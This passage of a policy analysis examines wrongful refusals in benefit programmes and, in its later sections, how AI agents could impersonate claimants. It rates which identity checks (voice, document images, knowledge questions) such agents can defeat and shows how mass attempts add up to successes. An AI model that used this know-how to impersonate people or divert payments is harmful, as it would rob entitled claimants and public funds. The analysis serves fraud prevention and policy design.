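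The office's best guess is that wrongful refusals left between $500 million and $1 billion a year unpaid, not counting money missed by eligible people who never applied. It also estimates that in most years, between 5 and 10 per cent of all applicants received a refusal from the department and then an approval from a judge.

A reversal rate of one half does not mean that half of all refusals were wrong, because the people who appeal are not a random sample of the people refused. The invented departments below each refuse 10,000 people, and the judges always decide correctly:

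| | Department A | Department B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| Appeals against wrong refusals | 270 (27%) | 400 (5%) |
| Correct refusals | 9,000 | 2,000 |
| Appeals against correct refusals | 270 (3%) | 400 (20%) |
| Appeals that succeed | 50% | 50% |
| Refusals that were wrong | 10% | 80% |

In general, if e is the share of refusals that are wrong, w the share of wrongly refused people who appeal, and r the share of correctly refused people who appeal, then:

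Share of appeals that succeed = ew / (ew + r(1 − e))

In Department A, people with good cases are much more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate is much higher than the error rate. In Department B, most people who were wrongly refused do not know they can appeal or cannot manage to, so the reversal rate is lower than the error rate. Someone who sees only the reversal rate cannot tell which department it came from.

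In an extreme case, California disqualified 3.4 million claimants on procedural grounds during the pandemic, and only about 200,000 of them appealed. Judges overturned 78 per cent of the appealed decisions. If the judges were right, about 156,000 disqualifications were wrong, or 4.6 per cent of the total, and about 44,000 were correct. The other 3.2 million claimants did not appeal, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 4.6 to nearly 99 per cent.

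The 78 per cent probably overstates the error rate somewhat, because impostors rarely appeal. But many genuine claimants also had reasons not to appeal, such as having found work or already sent the same documents twice. The Legislative Analyst's Office recommends that the State Auditor and appeals judges review a random sample of eligibility refusals, and that the state separately examine the circumstances behind procedural refusals. A random sample would give a better estimate because it would include people who never appealed.

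The legislature did not know how many people the department had disqualified. It had ordered weekly reports on claimants found ineligible, and the reported total was 705,000 by the end of June 2021. The department left out the 3.4 million people it had disqualified for breaking a procedural rule, because it did not count them as "found ineligible".

Winning an appeal also seldom changes the practice that caused the mistake. The department must follow precedents set by the full appeals board, but it has long tended not to contest individual judges' rulings against it, so those cases never reach the full board. The department could therefore lose nearly four in five procedural appeals without changing its procedures. The Legislative Analyst's Office recommends giving the board the authority and staff to correct such practices. Correcting them would also reduce the number of appeals, which may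 matter more if people start using software to file them in bulk.

### Payment during a dispute, and back pay

Even a fair appeal is of limited use to someone who cannot pay this month's rent. In normal times, 15 to 20 per cent of Californians who apply for unemployment benefits face a delay, and during the pandemic 30 to 50 per cent waited more than 21 days for a first payment. The pandemic figures exclude the extra delay for people whom the department refused but a judge later approved.

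The Legislative Analyst's Office suggests that the department could have made provisional payments while documents awaited processing. The merit of doing so depends mainly on how many of the disputed claims are genuine. If 100 disputes last eight weeks each, at the state's average benefit of about $330 a week, and 80 of the claimants are genuine, provisional payments get $211,200 to them on time and lose up to $52,800 to the others. If only 20 are genuine, the payments get $52,800 to them on time and lose up to $211,200. Provisional payment is therefore much better suited to a dispute over a missing middle name than to a batch of 1,700 claims from one address.

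It also carries a risk for honest people, because a claimant who loses may have to repay the money. Before the 2021 law, California sometimes billed workers for an "overpayment" and barred them from future benefits for misunderstanding a question on a form.

Back pay makes up for lost income, but not for an eviction or interest on a loan. It also removes a perverse incentive, because without it an agency saves money whenever it wrongly refuses someone. In California, workers who win an appeal still have to wait for the department to restore their payments. GiveDirectly began repaying the Congolese families about two years after its staff stole their transfers.

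Missed food rations are harder to compensate for than missed cash payments. In 2018 The Quint interviewed people who said that ration dealers had given them nothing for more than six months. A family that had bought food on credit during that time would need cash to repay the debt, so a late delivery of grain would only partly help.

### South Africa's online-only grant

An appeal can also fail because it repeats the check that caused the mistake. South Africa introduced its Social Relief of Distress grant in 2020 for working-age adults with little or no income. People could apply only online, and the social security agency automatically checked applicants' bank accounts and refused anyone who appeared to have received more than a set amount in a month. Such a check can count a loan or a gift from a relative as income.

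The Institute for Economic Justice, a research organisation, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants took the government to court. In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria ruled in their favour, holding that the online-only application process and the reliance on automated bank checks were unlawful. The groups had also objected that applicants could not submit new evidence on appeal. Without such evidence, a woman whose cousin had once passed money through her account would appear to have too much money to qualify each time the agency checked.

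The government applied for leave to appeal. In South Africa such an application normally suspends the court's order, so winning the case did not immediately give people another way to apply.

### Failed authentication in Indian law

Human Rights Watch's *India Top Court OKs Biometric ID Program* (2018) describes three groups of eligible families whom ration shops turned away. Some had no Aadhaar number, some had not linked their number to a ration card, and some failed the fingerprint check. Indian law protects each group differently.

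Section 7 of the Aadhaar Act, as published by the legal database Indian Kanoon, lets the government make a benefit conditional on authentication or on proof that the person has an Aadhaar number. The government can require people without a number to apply for one, but must meanwhile offer them an "alternate and viable means of identification". This protection does not cover an old man who has a number but whose fingerprints no longer match. He could show his Aadhaar card to prove he has a number, but that is little use if the ration shop's machine accepts only a fingerprint.

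The Supreme Court upheld most of the law in September 2018. The Hindu's *Aadhaar gets thumbs up from Supreme Court* reports that Justice Sikri, writing for the majority, said the court was not trivialising the exclusion of old, very young and disabled people. But he relied on the mistaken failure rate of 0.232 per cent, and reasoned that scrapping the system would disrupt the vast majority of cases, in which it worked. The court instead directed the government and UIDAI to make regulations so that entitled people would not lose benefits.

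The court's remedy makes sense even at the 6 per cent failure rate that UIDAI reported for fingerprints, because a state can offer a fallback to the people who fail without disrupting the system for everyone else. The low figure probably made a fallback seem less urgent. The India Forum also criticises the court for treating authentication failures as "disputed questions of fact" and declining to consider whether they violated the constitution. That left the people affected with a promise of future rules.

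The Quint reports that the majority also noted the Attorney General's assurance that nobody would be denied a subsidy for lack of Aadhaar. According to Frontline, a report published the day after the judgment said that Chunni Devi, a 75-year-old woman in Rajasthan, had starved to death after her husband's biometrics did not match at the ration shop. The assurance did not clearly cover him, because he had Aadhaar.

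Parliament filled this gap in July 2019 with an amending Act, published in the Gazette of India. If an authentication fails because of illness, injury, old age or "any technical or other reasons", the agency that requested it must provide another means of identification. This wording is broad enough to cover worn fingerprints, a broken scanner or a lost connection.

| The person's problem | Protection in the Act | Source |
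|---|---|---|
| No Aadhaar number | Another means of identification | Section 7 |
| Has a number, but the check fails | Another means of identification | Section 8, since July 2019 |
| Has a number, but nobody has linked it to the benefit record | Not clearly covered by either clause | |

The third row matters because unlinked records led to most of the card cancellations in Jharkhand. A family whose card no longer appears on the dealer's machine cannot try to authenticate, so a right that begins when authentication fails may not help them.

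The 2019 clause also sets no deadline for offering the alternative and no penalty for failing to offer one, and it leaves the choice of alternatives to regulations. Indian Kanoon's *Section 54(2)(f)* (2016) contains the power to make those regulations. UIDAI cited that power, among others, when it replaced its authentication regulations in November 2021 (Indian Kanoon, 2021), more than three years after the court's direction. A customer whom a dealer turns away must know that the right exists and find an official willing to enforce it.

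### The notification of 14 October 2026

In October 2026 Indian newspapers reported an apparently much stronger guarantee. Patrika reported that the Ministry of Social Justice and Empowerment had given the public great relief, and that eligible people would now receive benefits even without Aadhaar. It mentioned old people who had lost rations and pensions because their fingerprints were worn. Amar Ujala's *Centre Issues New Aadhaar Verification Rules* (2026) also presented the notification as a general rule for government benefits.

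The notification, dated 14 October, covers only one scholarship. According to Jagran Josh's *PM CARES for Children Scholarship* (2026), it applies to pupils in Classes 1 to 12 who receive the Special Scholarship under PM CARES for Children, a scheme for children who lost their parents in the pandemic. It does not cover rations or pensions, which other departments run. Its main effect is to introduce an Aadhaar requirement for these pupils, who must now authenticate or prove that they have an Aadhaar number.

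The relief reported in The Indian Awaaz's *Govt makes Aadhaar mandatory for Children Scheme of PM CARES* (2026) is a set of exceptions to the Aadhaar requirement. A child without an Aadhaar number can submit an enrolment slip, proof of age and a document showing the relationship to a parent or guardian. Recipients aged 18 or over can submit the slip with a voter card, passport, driving licence or similar document. If authentication fails, officials should try another biometric or a one-time password where feasible, and no child may lose the scholarship as a result.

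The requirement is new for this scholarship, but the exceptions largely restate the Aadhaar Act. They usefully add lists of accepted documents, so an official can no longer reject a birth certificate because the Act does not mention it. Two days later, the ministry issued a similar notification for another scholarship, for younger pupils from Scheduled Castes and other eligible groups. Departments seem to reuse much of the same wording each time they bring a scheme under Aadhaar.

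The misleading reports could still cause harm. A widow who takes one to her ration dealer will learn, correctly, that the notification doesn't apply to her. She may then give up, although the 2019 amendment already entitles her to prove her identity another way.

In October, Delhi's government required proof of Aadhaar for its electricity subsidy, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Aadhaar proof mandatory for Delhi power subsidy beneficiaries* (2026). But in November it made Aadhaar authentication voluntary on its new citizen data platform, where people can use a voter card or driving licence instead. Hindustan Times' *Delhi government allows voter ID, driving licence for citizen services* (2026) adds that the city's IT department must tell Aadhaar holders about these alternatives. A similar duty on ration shops would cost very little, and they could perhaps meet it with a notice beside the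 scanner.

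## AI agents that pass as other people

Helplines, fallback documents and appeals exist for people whom an identity check has wrongly refused, but impostors can use them too. Until recently, somebody had to fill in the forms, answer the agency's letters and wait on hold for every stolen name. An impersonating agent, which is an AI agent that presents itself to a system as a particular person without that person's consent, could take over that work.

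An AI agent could handle a fraudulent claim from start to finish, whereas a forged document or a cloned voice gets a thief past one check. The agent could fill in the form, upload the documents, answer a follow-up question consistently with what it wrote three weeks earlier, phone the helpline and appeal against a refusal. One criminal could run thousands of copies, each posing as a different person.

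As of late 2026, commercial AI agents can operate websites, hold spoken conversations and work on one task for hours without supervision. *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that attackers now use agents to steal login details. It is much less clear how often anyone has combined these abilities to claim a benefit.

### What officials have confirmed

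In the clearest case, somebody used an AI chatbot to pose as beneficiaries, contact customer service staff and redirect monthly payments to other accounts, according to the US Social Security Administration's inspector general's office (SSA OIG, 2023). The chatbot used overseas phone numbers, and rings of "money mules", people who move stolen money for criminals, collected the proceeds inside the United States. Anthony Monaco, the agent in charge of the office's major case unit, told the television station WMAR that such callers use either a synthetic voice or an altered one.

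This kind of theft does more direct harm than a false claim because it leaves an entitled person without income as well as costing the government money. A single diverted pension therefore causes both an inclusion error and an exclusion error.

It isn't clear how much of the work the chatbot did alone, but people moved the money. As of early December 2026, no case of an autonomous agent defrauding a benefit programme from start to finish has been publicly confirmed. Such a case could have gone unnoticed, because a competent agent would leave much the same records as a person at a keyboard, and investigators might not recognise it.

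Officials have since described a wider range of methods. Anderson (2026), in *Written Testimony*, told Congress in June that criminals can use AI to divert deposits, forge identity documents, fake voices and videos, and create synthetic identities, which are invented people built partly from real data. Graham (2026), in *AI ‘is changing the game’ in fraud threats and prevention efforts*, quotes another official from the same office, who said in September that criminals "are looking towards AI to commit fraud". Neither statement helps much in judging how common the problem is. Anderson gives examples of AI fraud but no number of cases or amount stolen.

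The largest current investigation concerns American student aid. People apply for this aid online and colleges send cheques to enrolled students, though it isn't poverty relief. ABC News' *'It's appalling': Feds ramp up investigations of 'ghost student' fraud* (2026) reports that the FBI knows of 830,000 fraudulent accounts used to steal more than $130 million, and has opened 47 investigations. The average is about $157 per account, but a thief applied for about $10,000 in loans in one victim's name, so most of the accounts probably received little or nothing.

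The U.S. Department of Education (2025) blamed "AI bots pretending to be students", among others, for more than $1 billion in attempted student aid theft that it had stopped that year. IBTimes UK's *'Ghost Student' Fraudsters Use AI and Stolen IDs* (2026) describes allegations that fraudsters used AI to help with coursework. If a college releases money only to students who hand in work, AI could do one of the few tasks that used to take a thief real effort for each false name. The $1 billion may overstate the attempted theft, because it is the value of everything the department's controls stopped and would include aid for any genuine students who failed the new identity check or gave up.

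An attack on Britain's benefit system was a different kind of crime from impersonation, though the two are sometimes mentioned together. On 26 November 2026 the Department for Work and Pensions took its online services down after hackers attacked its computers, and the government called the attack AI-enabled. The prime minister did not explain whether AI had assisted human hackers or an agent had carried out the attack itself (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*). Payments continued, and the department had found no evidence that the attackers took customers' data.

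Companies that sell defences make stronger claims. In ExecutiveBiz's *Rogue AI Agents Power Identity Fraud Against State, Local Agencies*, the identity-verification company Socure says that criminal groups already use AI agents to automate attacks on state and local governments. This may be true, but Socure profits from alarm about such attacks, so independent evidence would help. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, expects "semi-autonomous agents" and other AI tools to bring back the large-scale unemployment benefit fraud of the pandemic or create new problems. Its forecast is based on what the technology can do, and is reasonable because criminals already had the stolen data and the organisation.

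### How exposed each check is

An agent's chances vary a great deal along the delivery chain:

| Check | Exposure to an impersonating agent | Basis for the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Picture of an identity document | Moderate, or high where the check covers only general appearance | One expert test, and cases at financial firms |
| Face and liveness check on a phone | Probably high, but with no public success rate | Official warnings, and losses at financial firms |
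| Voice on the phone | High | A Social Security investigation |
| Knowledge questions | High | Inference from the price of stolen data |
| Fingerprint taken in person | Low at the scanner | Inference from how the check works |

The best available test of document forgery is *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (Vinogradov, January 2026). It had publicly available image generators draw documents from scratch, place a blank document into a realistic photograph, change the portrait and add printed text. The results looked plausible at a glance, but the details were wrong. Some of the lettering was nonsense, some cards were the wrong size for the scene, and the models smoothed away the fine security patterns in the background. Several models responded to the word "California" by putting prominent bears on driving licences.

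The paper concludes that these models pose a limited threat to checks that examine a document's material and texture. But remote benefit applications often involve a much cruder check. Vinogradov inspected the images as a document examiner would and did not measure how many a real verification service would accept. A blurred photograph also hides the details an examiner needs. The paper cites cases of people passing checks at financial firms with manipulated documents, which suggests that some services look only at general appearance. The tests used the generators without special adaptation, and newer ones have come out since January.

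Singapore's financial regulator suggests asking for a short video of the holder tilting the document to show its hologram. That would make forgery harder, but it would also add a step that a farmer with a cheap phone could get wrong.

There is less evidence on faked faces. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Wall Street*, list 17 kinds of attack on financial AI systems, including deepfakes that defeat customer identity checks. They warn that researchers have tested many defences only on simplified benchmarks, so laboratory detection rates may not hold in real use. The setting probably matters as much as the software, because staff at a counter can see who is in front of the camera, while a remote check depends on the pictures a phone sends. India's growing use of face authentication helps old people with worn fingerprints, but it may add risk where people complete the check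 alone at home.

The evidence against voice checks is the most direct, because the Social Security chatbots dealt with real staff. Other evidence suggests that the problem was small until recently. According to Government Executive (2025), the Social Security Administration checked benefit claims made by phone in 2025 and found almost no fraud. But those figures left out phone requests to change the account a benefit goes to, which is what the chatbots had asked for. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *AI and the Risks of Social Security Fraud* also says that voice imitation and deepfakes are not yet the most common form of Social Security fraud.

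Closing the phone channel would seriously harm the blind people who depend on it. Oommen and Sharma interviewed one blind person who had heard AI copies of voices and could not tell them from real ones. This person worried that voice checks might be the most vulnerable to AI, while visual checks remained unusable for blind people.

Knowledge questions ask for facts such as a date of birth or an old address. *Stolen IDs sold for 'Happy Meal' prices* (Macias, 2026) reports a former inspector general's testimony that a stolen identity can cost less than a fast-food meal. An AI agent with the stolen data could answer immediately and correctly, while a genuine claimant may not remember which address she gave ten years ago. The questions could then exclude more genuine claimants than impostors.

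An AI agent cannot provide a fingerprint at a ration shop, so a criminal would need an accomplice at the counter or false fingerprints on file. Corrupt insiders could arrange either before AI agents existed. But a fingerprint check protects only the transaction it is part of, so even a programme with excellent scanners is only as secure as the weakest channel through which people can redirect a payment. For example, if someone persuades a helpline to change the bank account or phone number on a record, the next payment goes elsewhere without a fingerprint scan.

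### Fake officials and invented schemes

Criminals can also bypass the agency's checks by deceiving the recipient, who can pass them all. The inspector general's January 2026 testimony (SSA OIG, 2026) describes callers who tell people to pay a fine, fix a problem with their Social Security number or hand over information to get a higher benefit. Some send letters on official-looking letterhead, signed with the names of real employees. They ask for hard-to-trace payments, such as gift cards, cryptocurrency or gold bars.

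AI could make such approaches easier to personalise and harder to doubt, for example by cloning an official's voice for a phone call. There is no good estimate of how much money recipients lose this way. Anderson cites a figure of $15.9 billion for American consumers' losses to scams in 2025, but it covers all scams, with or without AI.

Fraudsters can start without a stolen identity if they invent a scheme. A message can promise a new grant and ask for an identity number, a PIN and a small fee. Many people would find it hard to tell the fake scheme from a real one, because real schemes, such as Togo's Novissi, can also appear suddenly and ask for an identity number by phone. In October 2026, after Indian newspapers wrongly reported that everyone could now get benefits without Aadhaar, a caller offering to "activate" the new right might have deceived many people.

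Agencies' own fraud controls add to the confusion. After its mass suspension of claims, California emailed people to ask them to prove who they were. People learn to distrust unexpected messages that set a deadline and ask for identity documents. A claimant who ignores a genuine request loses her income, but if she answers a fake one, she gives away her credentials.

The usual error rates don't include much of this harm. If a pensioner collects her money and then gives it to a fake official, the payment still reached the right person, so it counts as neither an exclusion error nor leakage. If she gives away her login details instead, a thief can redirect next month's pension. An AI agent could redirect the pensions of everyone who fell for the same message in a matter of minutes.

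### If impersonation triples

Suppose a programme receives 950,000 honest claims and 50,000 fraudulent ones. Its filter catches 95 per cent of the fraudulent claims and blocks 5 per cent of the honest ones. AI agents then triple the number of fraudulent claims and make them more convincing, so the filter catches only 80 per cent. The agency can catch 95 per cent again only by treating weaker signs as suspicious, which blocks 15 per cent of honest claims.

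| | Before | More and better impersonation | After the agency tightens its filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest claims | 950,000 | 950,000 | 950,000 |
| Fraudulent claims | 50,000 | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| Share of frauds caught | 95% | 80% | 95% |
| Frauds paid | 2,500 | 30,000 | 7,500 |
| Honest people blocked | 47,500 | 47,500 | 142,500 |

The number of frauds paid first rises twelvefold, because there are three times as many attempts and the filter misses 20 per cent of them instead of 5. Tightening the filter then stops 22,500 frauds but blocks 95,000 more honest people, or about four for each fraud stopped. The programme still pays three times as many frauds as it did at the start.

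Whether the tighter filter is worth using depends on how many of the honest claimants it blocks are eventually paid. If each claim is worth $2,000, the filter keeps $45 million from thieves and holds back $190 million from honest claimants. With quick reviews and back pay, most of the $190 million is only delayed. But if more than about 24 per cent of the extra honest claimants it blocks are never paid, they lose more than the $45 million kept from thieves.

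An agency could easily overlook the damage, because exactly half of the blocked claims are fraudulent in both the first and last columns. Managers who judged the filter by that share would see no change, although it was blocking three times as many honest people.

All these figures are invented, and nobody has measured how much agents would reduce a benefit agency's detection rate. The example assumes that the agency relies on suspicion alone. A real agency might find better evidence, such as links between bank accounts, and avoid most of the extra wrongful blocks.

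### Helplines and appeals full of machines

The tighter filter in the example blocks 285,000 claims, both honest and fraudulent, up from 95,000. If each employee checked 24 claims a day, as in California, checking them all would take nearly 11,900 days of staff work instead of about 4,000. Agents could slow the checks further by using the same helplines and appeals as people the agency has wrongly blocked.

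If a helpline can answer 5,000 calls a day and 6,000 honest people ring, five in six get through. If AI agents add 24,000 calls and staff answer at random, only one in six honest callers gets through. It could be worse in practice, because software can stay on hold all day and redial at once, while a person with a prepaid phone runs out of credit. Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, makes a similar prediction in *The agentic caller always rings at scale* (McConvey, 2026), warning that AI callers can use up a support line's capacity and distort the figures managers use to track fraud and performance.

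Some helplines have no spare capacity. SecurityWeek describes a victim of student aid fraud who called the Social Security Administration to report identity theft and spent five hours on hold without reaching anyone. AI agents could make such waits longer, though they did not cause this one.

If an agency tried to hang up on synthetic voices, it would also cut off people with speech impairments who talk through a device, and authorised agents, which openly act for people who have given them permission.

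AI agents would also change the appeals process, because few impostors now bother to appeal. Suppose a fifth of the 142,500 honest people in the last column appeal, along with 1 per cent of the 142,500 impostors the filter has caught, and judges always decide correctly. The judges would receive about 30,000 appeals, and 95 per cent would succeed. If agents appealed on behalf of every impostor and the number of honest appeals stayed the same, the judges would receive 171,000 appeals, and 17 per cent would succeed.

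Honest claimants would wait nearly six times as long if the number of judges stayed the same. The agency could also cite the low success rate as proof that its refusals were sound, even though it had wrongly refused as many people as before.

Failure to reply, which California often treated as a sign of fraud, would also lose its value as evidence. An agent impersonating someone would open the agency's email at once and reply before the deadline with every document attached, so a missing reply might suggest a confused or busy person more than a thief.

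The British attack gives some idea of what happens when people lose their usual access to the benefits system. Faisal (2026), in *UK PM Confirms DWP Cyberattack Was AI-Enabled as AI Attacks Surge*, reports that the shutdown disrupted new claims and changes to existing ones, and that the department put an extra 600 staff on its helplines. Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, was back online by 2 December, but Semblen's *UK DWP cyber-attack* (2026) lists the services for pensions and disability payments as still offline. Existing recipients were still paid, so the people most at risk were those who had just lost a job or become disabled and had not yet claimed.

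### What still limits attackers

A thief profits from a false claim only when the money reaches an account the thief controls. Investigators traced more than 400 aid applications at one American college to a handful of reused phone numbers (Fortune, 2025). The Education Department also linked some $30 million in aid to the identities of dead people, which checking death records could have caught. *"Ghost students" stole millions in federal aid* (TechSpot, 2026) describes how unusual patterns in the aid data led prosecutors to charge five people and seize more than $750,000 in cryptocurrency.

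Collecting the stolen money usually requires people, who expect to be paid and may expose the fraud. ABC News reports the prosecutors' case against one of the five, a nursing assistant in Nebraska who has pleaded not guilty. He allegedly enrolled at colleges in stolen names, received the colleges' cheques and sent as much as 70 per cent of the money to two brothers in Kenya. If so, he kept at least 30 per cent for work that AI could not easily do. His roommate, whom he had allegedly tried to recruit, reported him.

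The number of accounts a thief needs depends on the programme's rules. In the invented example, the thief needs only 600 accounts for the 30,000 fraudulent claims that got through if 50 claims can share an account, but 30,000 if each account can receive only one person's benefit. If payments must be collected in person and an accomplice can safely collect for 20 different names a day, collecting 30,000 monthly payments takes 1,500 days of work every month, in front of staff and cameras.

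These limits could weaken. Investigators may have caught only the careless criminals, who made mistakes such as reusing a phone number. Many banks and mobile money companies let people open accounts remotely with a picture of a document and a selfie, so agents that can defeat those checks for a benefit claim may also be able to open accounts to receive the money. Insiders can also supply accounts, as GiveDirectly staff in the Democratic Republic of Congo did when they kept recipients' SIM cards.

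Payout checks also don't help when the claimant really is the account holder. *AI may be creating new fraudsters, not just enabling existing ones* (Singal, 2026) reports research by the identity-verification company Socure suggesting that AI is spreading fraud among ordinary consumers and that offenders exploit genuine identities. For example, someone could invent a plausible work history with a chatbot's help and then claim in her own name.

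Within those limits, looking for shared accounts, phones and devices is one of the better defences, because most honest claimants never notice it. Those who do are mainly poor families who share one phone or bank account, which can look like a fraud ring in the data. The agency can usually tell the two apart with a call or a visit, provided it does so before stopping the money.

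## Stronger identity checks and whom they would exclude

Checking for bank accounts and phones shared between applications catches thieves after they have applied. Other defences against software agents that impersonate people ask applicants for something software can't easily fake, such as a secret key stored in a phone, a visit to an office or a bank account in the right name, but some people who are entitled to payments can't provide these.

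### What the American guidelines require

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body, writes guidance on identity checks for federal agencies and the companies that carry out checks for them. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) sets three levels of identity proofing:

| Level | What the applicant must do | Attacks it is meant to limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Show one piece of evidence and confirm that it is theirs, remotely or in person | Automated mass enrolment, invented people |
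| 2 | Show stronger evidence or more of it, remotely or in person | Targeted attacks, stolen documents, simple forgeries |
| 3 | Attend a supervised session on site and give a biometric | Advanced forgeries and deception |

According to NIST's list of changes, this revision added controls for deepfakes and injection attacks. In an injection attack, a criminal feeds forged images directly into the data stream instead of showing them to a camera. Companies must now look for signs of this, such as a virtual camera, and staff on video calls must ask applicants to make unexpected movements. NIST acknowledges in the guidelines that every kind of remote identity proofing remains vulnerable in some way.

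They also limit error rates. Face-matching software may reject at most 1 in 100 genuine people and accept at most 1 in 10,000 wrong ones. Document scanners may reject up to 10 per cent of genuine documents and accept up to 10 per cent of fakes. If a service only just met these limits, and its face-matching and document errors were unrelated, about 11 per cent of honest applicants would fail on the first try.

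The limits also show why AI agents benefit from making many attempts. They allow up to 7 per cent of attempts to fool the camera, for example with a mask or a recording, to succeed. On the same assumptions, a thief who also used a fake document would get through about 0.7 per cent of the time. A person working by hand would gain little at that rate, but an agent that made 10,000 attempts would succeed about 70 times.

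The software's error rate for any group may be at most 25 per cent higher than its overall rate. NIST requires companies to consider sex, age and skin tone but does not name disability. The limits for document checks also count only pictures that the software could process, so a blind applicant who never takes a usable photograph does not affect the rejection rate.

For people who can't complete the normal process, NIST recommends "trusted referees", trained staff who can consider unusual evidence. It also recommends letting someone who has already proved their identity, such as a social worker, vouch for the applicant. But a company can follow the guidelines without offering adults either option, as long as it documents how it handles exceptions.

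### Signed credentials on a phone

A signed credential is a digital document, such as a driving licence stored on a phone, with a cryptographic signature from the office that issued it. The signature depends on a pair of linked numbers called keys. The owner signs with a secret private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDID*, describe four steps, which would work like this for a woman claiming a benefit:

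1. Request: her phone creates a pair of keys and sends the licensing office a signed request with her name and date of birth.
2. Issue: the office checks these details, signs them with its own private key and sends the credential to her phone.
3. Present: when she claims, the benefit agency sends her phone a random number that it will not use again. She unlocks the phone, which signs the credential together with that number.
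4. Verify: the agency uses the public keys to check that the office issued the credential and that her phone signed the new number.

Signed credentials would stop most of the document forgery that AI has made easy, because an image generator can draw a convincing licence but can't produce the issuing office's digital signature. A thief also can't reuse a recording of an earlier presentation, because the agency sends a different number each time.

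The weak point is enrolment. Xu and colleagues assume that the issuing office does its job correctly, but if it gives a credential to an impostor, every later check will accept the impostor as the rightful holder. The office must also be able to replace credentials when phones are lost, and a thief can ask for a replacement too. A valid signature does not show who is holding the phone either, because, as Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Binding Agent ID*, keys prove possession but do not identify the person using them.

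People without a smartphone can't use these credentials. Requiring them would exclude most poor women in rural Togo, where only a third of women owned a phone of any kind. A mobile driving licence also requires an existing record at the motor-vehicle office, according to NIST, so it doesn't help people who have never had a licence or other state ID.

Kimery (2026) reports in *AI fraud accelerates US' shift toward cryptographic digital identity* that NIST, Congress and the Treasury are all moving towards this technology. Acceptance is still limited, and NIST's identity programme lead, Ryan Galluzzo, says in Biometric Update's *NIST shifts focus from mobile driver's license technology to adoption* that few of the organisations that could accept mobile licences know what to do with them.

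### Proving that one is a person, without a name

A signed credential can reveal less than a paper document. Lin and colleagues describe credentials that use a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The owner can prove she is over 18, or that an approved institution has checked her identity, without giving her name or date of birth.

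Proof of personhood would also show that she is a unique person. An issuer would give each person only one credential. Her phone would use hers to calculate a different code for each service, and her code at a given service would never change. A grant programme could then spot a second application from her without learning who she was, and two programmes could not use their codes to link her records.

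Limiting the number of calls per credential could help a helpline swamped by AI callers. If each credential allowed three calls a day, a criminal would need 8,000 credentials to make the 24,000 daily calls in the earlier example. Honest callers would still have to wait, but with far fewer AI callers ahead of them.

Anonymous credentials are less useful for deciding whom to pay, because most welfare programmes must check a person's income, age or land, which usually requires a name. They would suit a payment that goes to everyone, or a limit on how many applications one person can start. People could also sell or rent out their credentials, and those most tempted to do so may be the poor people the programme is meant to help.

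The issuer also has to check that nobody enrols twice, which again raises the problem of false matches. NIST allows false matches in up to 1 in 1,000 searches, which could mean 100,000 of them in a country of 100 million people. It requires a person to review each one before the issuer turns anyone away, which is sensible but needs a lot of staff.

*Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy*, the 2020 paper that discusses Aadhaar's error rates, examines an identity check that doesn't use biometrics. People would gather at many places at the same time and each receive one token, so nobody could collect tokens at two places. This would work for someone with worn fingerprints and no papers, but it would exclude anyone who was ill, at work or unable to travel that day.

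### In person or by post

At NIST's highest level, trained staff must inspect the applicant's documents, collect at least one biometric, and check the fingers for putty or glue. The staff member can appear by video, but only through a secure kiosk that the company controls. Because an AI agent can't walk into an office, this would stop voice clones, generated documents and injected video, and would force a criminal to find a human accomplice for each visit.

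A stronger identity check would not stop corrupt staff, such as the GiveDirectly employees who stole transfers in the Democratic Republic of Congo. It also would not stop a thief from changing a pensioner's account details by telephone a month after the check.

In-person proofing is hardest on disabled people, carers, people in remote villages and workers who lose a day's wage by attending. Home visits or mobile offices would help them, but the government would have to pay for these. One visit at enrolment is also much less of a burden than a monthly identity check.

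A letter can provide some of the same protection. For its middle level, NIST lets applicants prove that a document is theirs by returning a code mailed to their address, which the company must first confirm with an authoritative source. A criminal with 10,000 stolen identities would have to intercept letters to thousands of addresses, which software can't do alone.

Posted codes are a good defence against mass fraud but a poor one against fraud within a family, because an abusive husband who lives at the address has to intercept only one letter. NIST warns about relatives and about criminals who redirect mail. Posted codes also exclude homeless people and those who have recently moved.

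Staff may handle coercion better than software, because a fingerprint check on a phone can't detect whether a relative is pressuring the owner. NIST requires staff to learn the signs that someone is pressuring an applicant and to have a discreet way of reporting it.

### Checking the account before paying

Governments can also check a payment just before sending it. The US Treasury's Do Not Pay service lets agencies check a recipient's identity, eligibility and bank details (Bureau of the Fiscal Service, *About Do Not Pay*). In January 2026, Treasury official Renata Miskell told Congress that the department was adding three checks to the payments it sends: whether the payee is dead, whether the bank account is open and belongs to the payee, and whether the payee has a valid tax or Social Security number (*Statement of Renata Miskell*, 2026).

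The best-known result comes only from the check on deaths, so it doesn't measure how many living people were impersonated. U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Successfully Implements New Safeguard to Stop Payments to Deceased Individuals* reports that the department screened more than 885 million payments, worth about $2.77 trillion. It matched over 4,900 of them, worth about $99 million, to dead payees and returned them to the agencies for review before any money went out. This was about one payment in 180,000.

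By October the totals had risen to 1.1 billion payments screened and about 13,500 returned, worth $175 million, according to *Treasury Expands Do Not Pay to 99% of Federal Programs* (2026). If these totals include the earlier ones, the check flagged about one in 25,000 of the later payments, seven times the earlier rate. The update does not explain the increase.

It also says that all $175 million "would have gone to deceased individuals", although the earlier announcement said that agencies still had to review the flagged payments. Neither announcement says how many payees turned out to be alive. That number matters because a living pensioner wrongly recorded as dead loses her income until someone corrects the mistake.

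The sum is small compared with the $233 billion to $521 billion that GAO estimates the federal government loses to fraud each year. The 99 per cent in the update's title is the share of federal programmes with access to Do Not Pay, up from 4 per cent a year earlier. Programmes with access may not use every check well.

The check on account ownership is more relevant to impersonating agents. It became fully operational only on 30 September 2026. If a chatbot persuades a helpline to send a pension to a thief's account, the account holder's name should differ from the pensioner's, and the Treasury can hold the payment. The check would not catch a thief who had opened an account in the pensioner's name. It could also stop legitimate payments to a woman whose bank still uses her maiden name, or to someone who relies on a relative's account.

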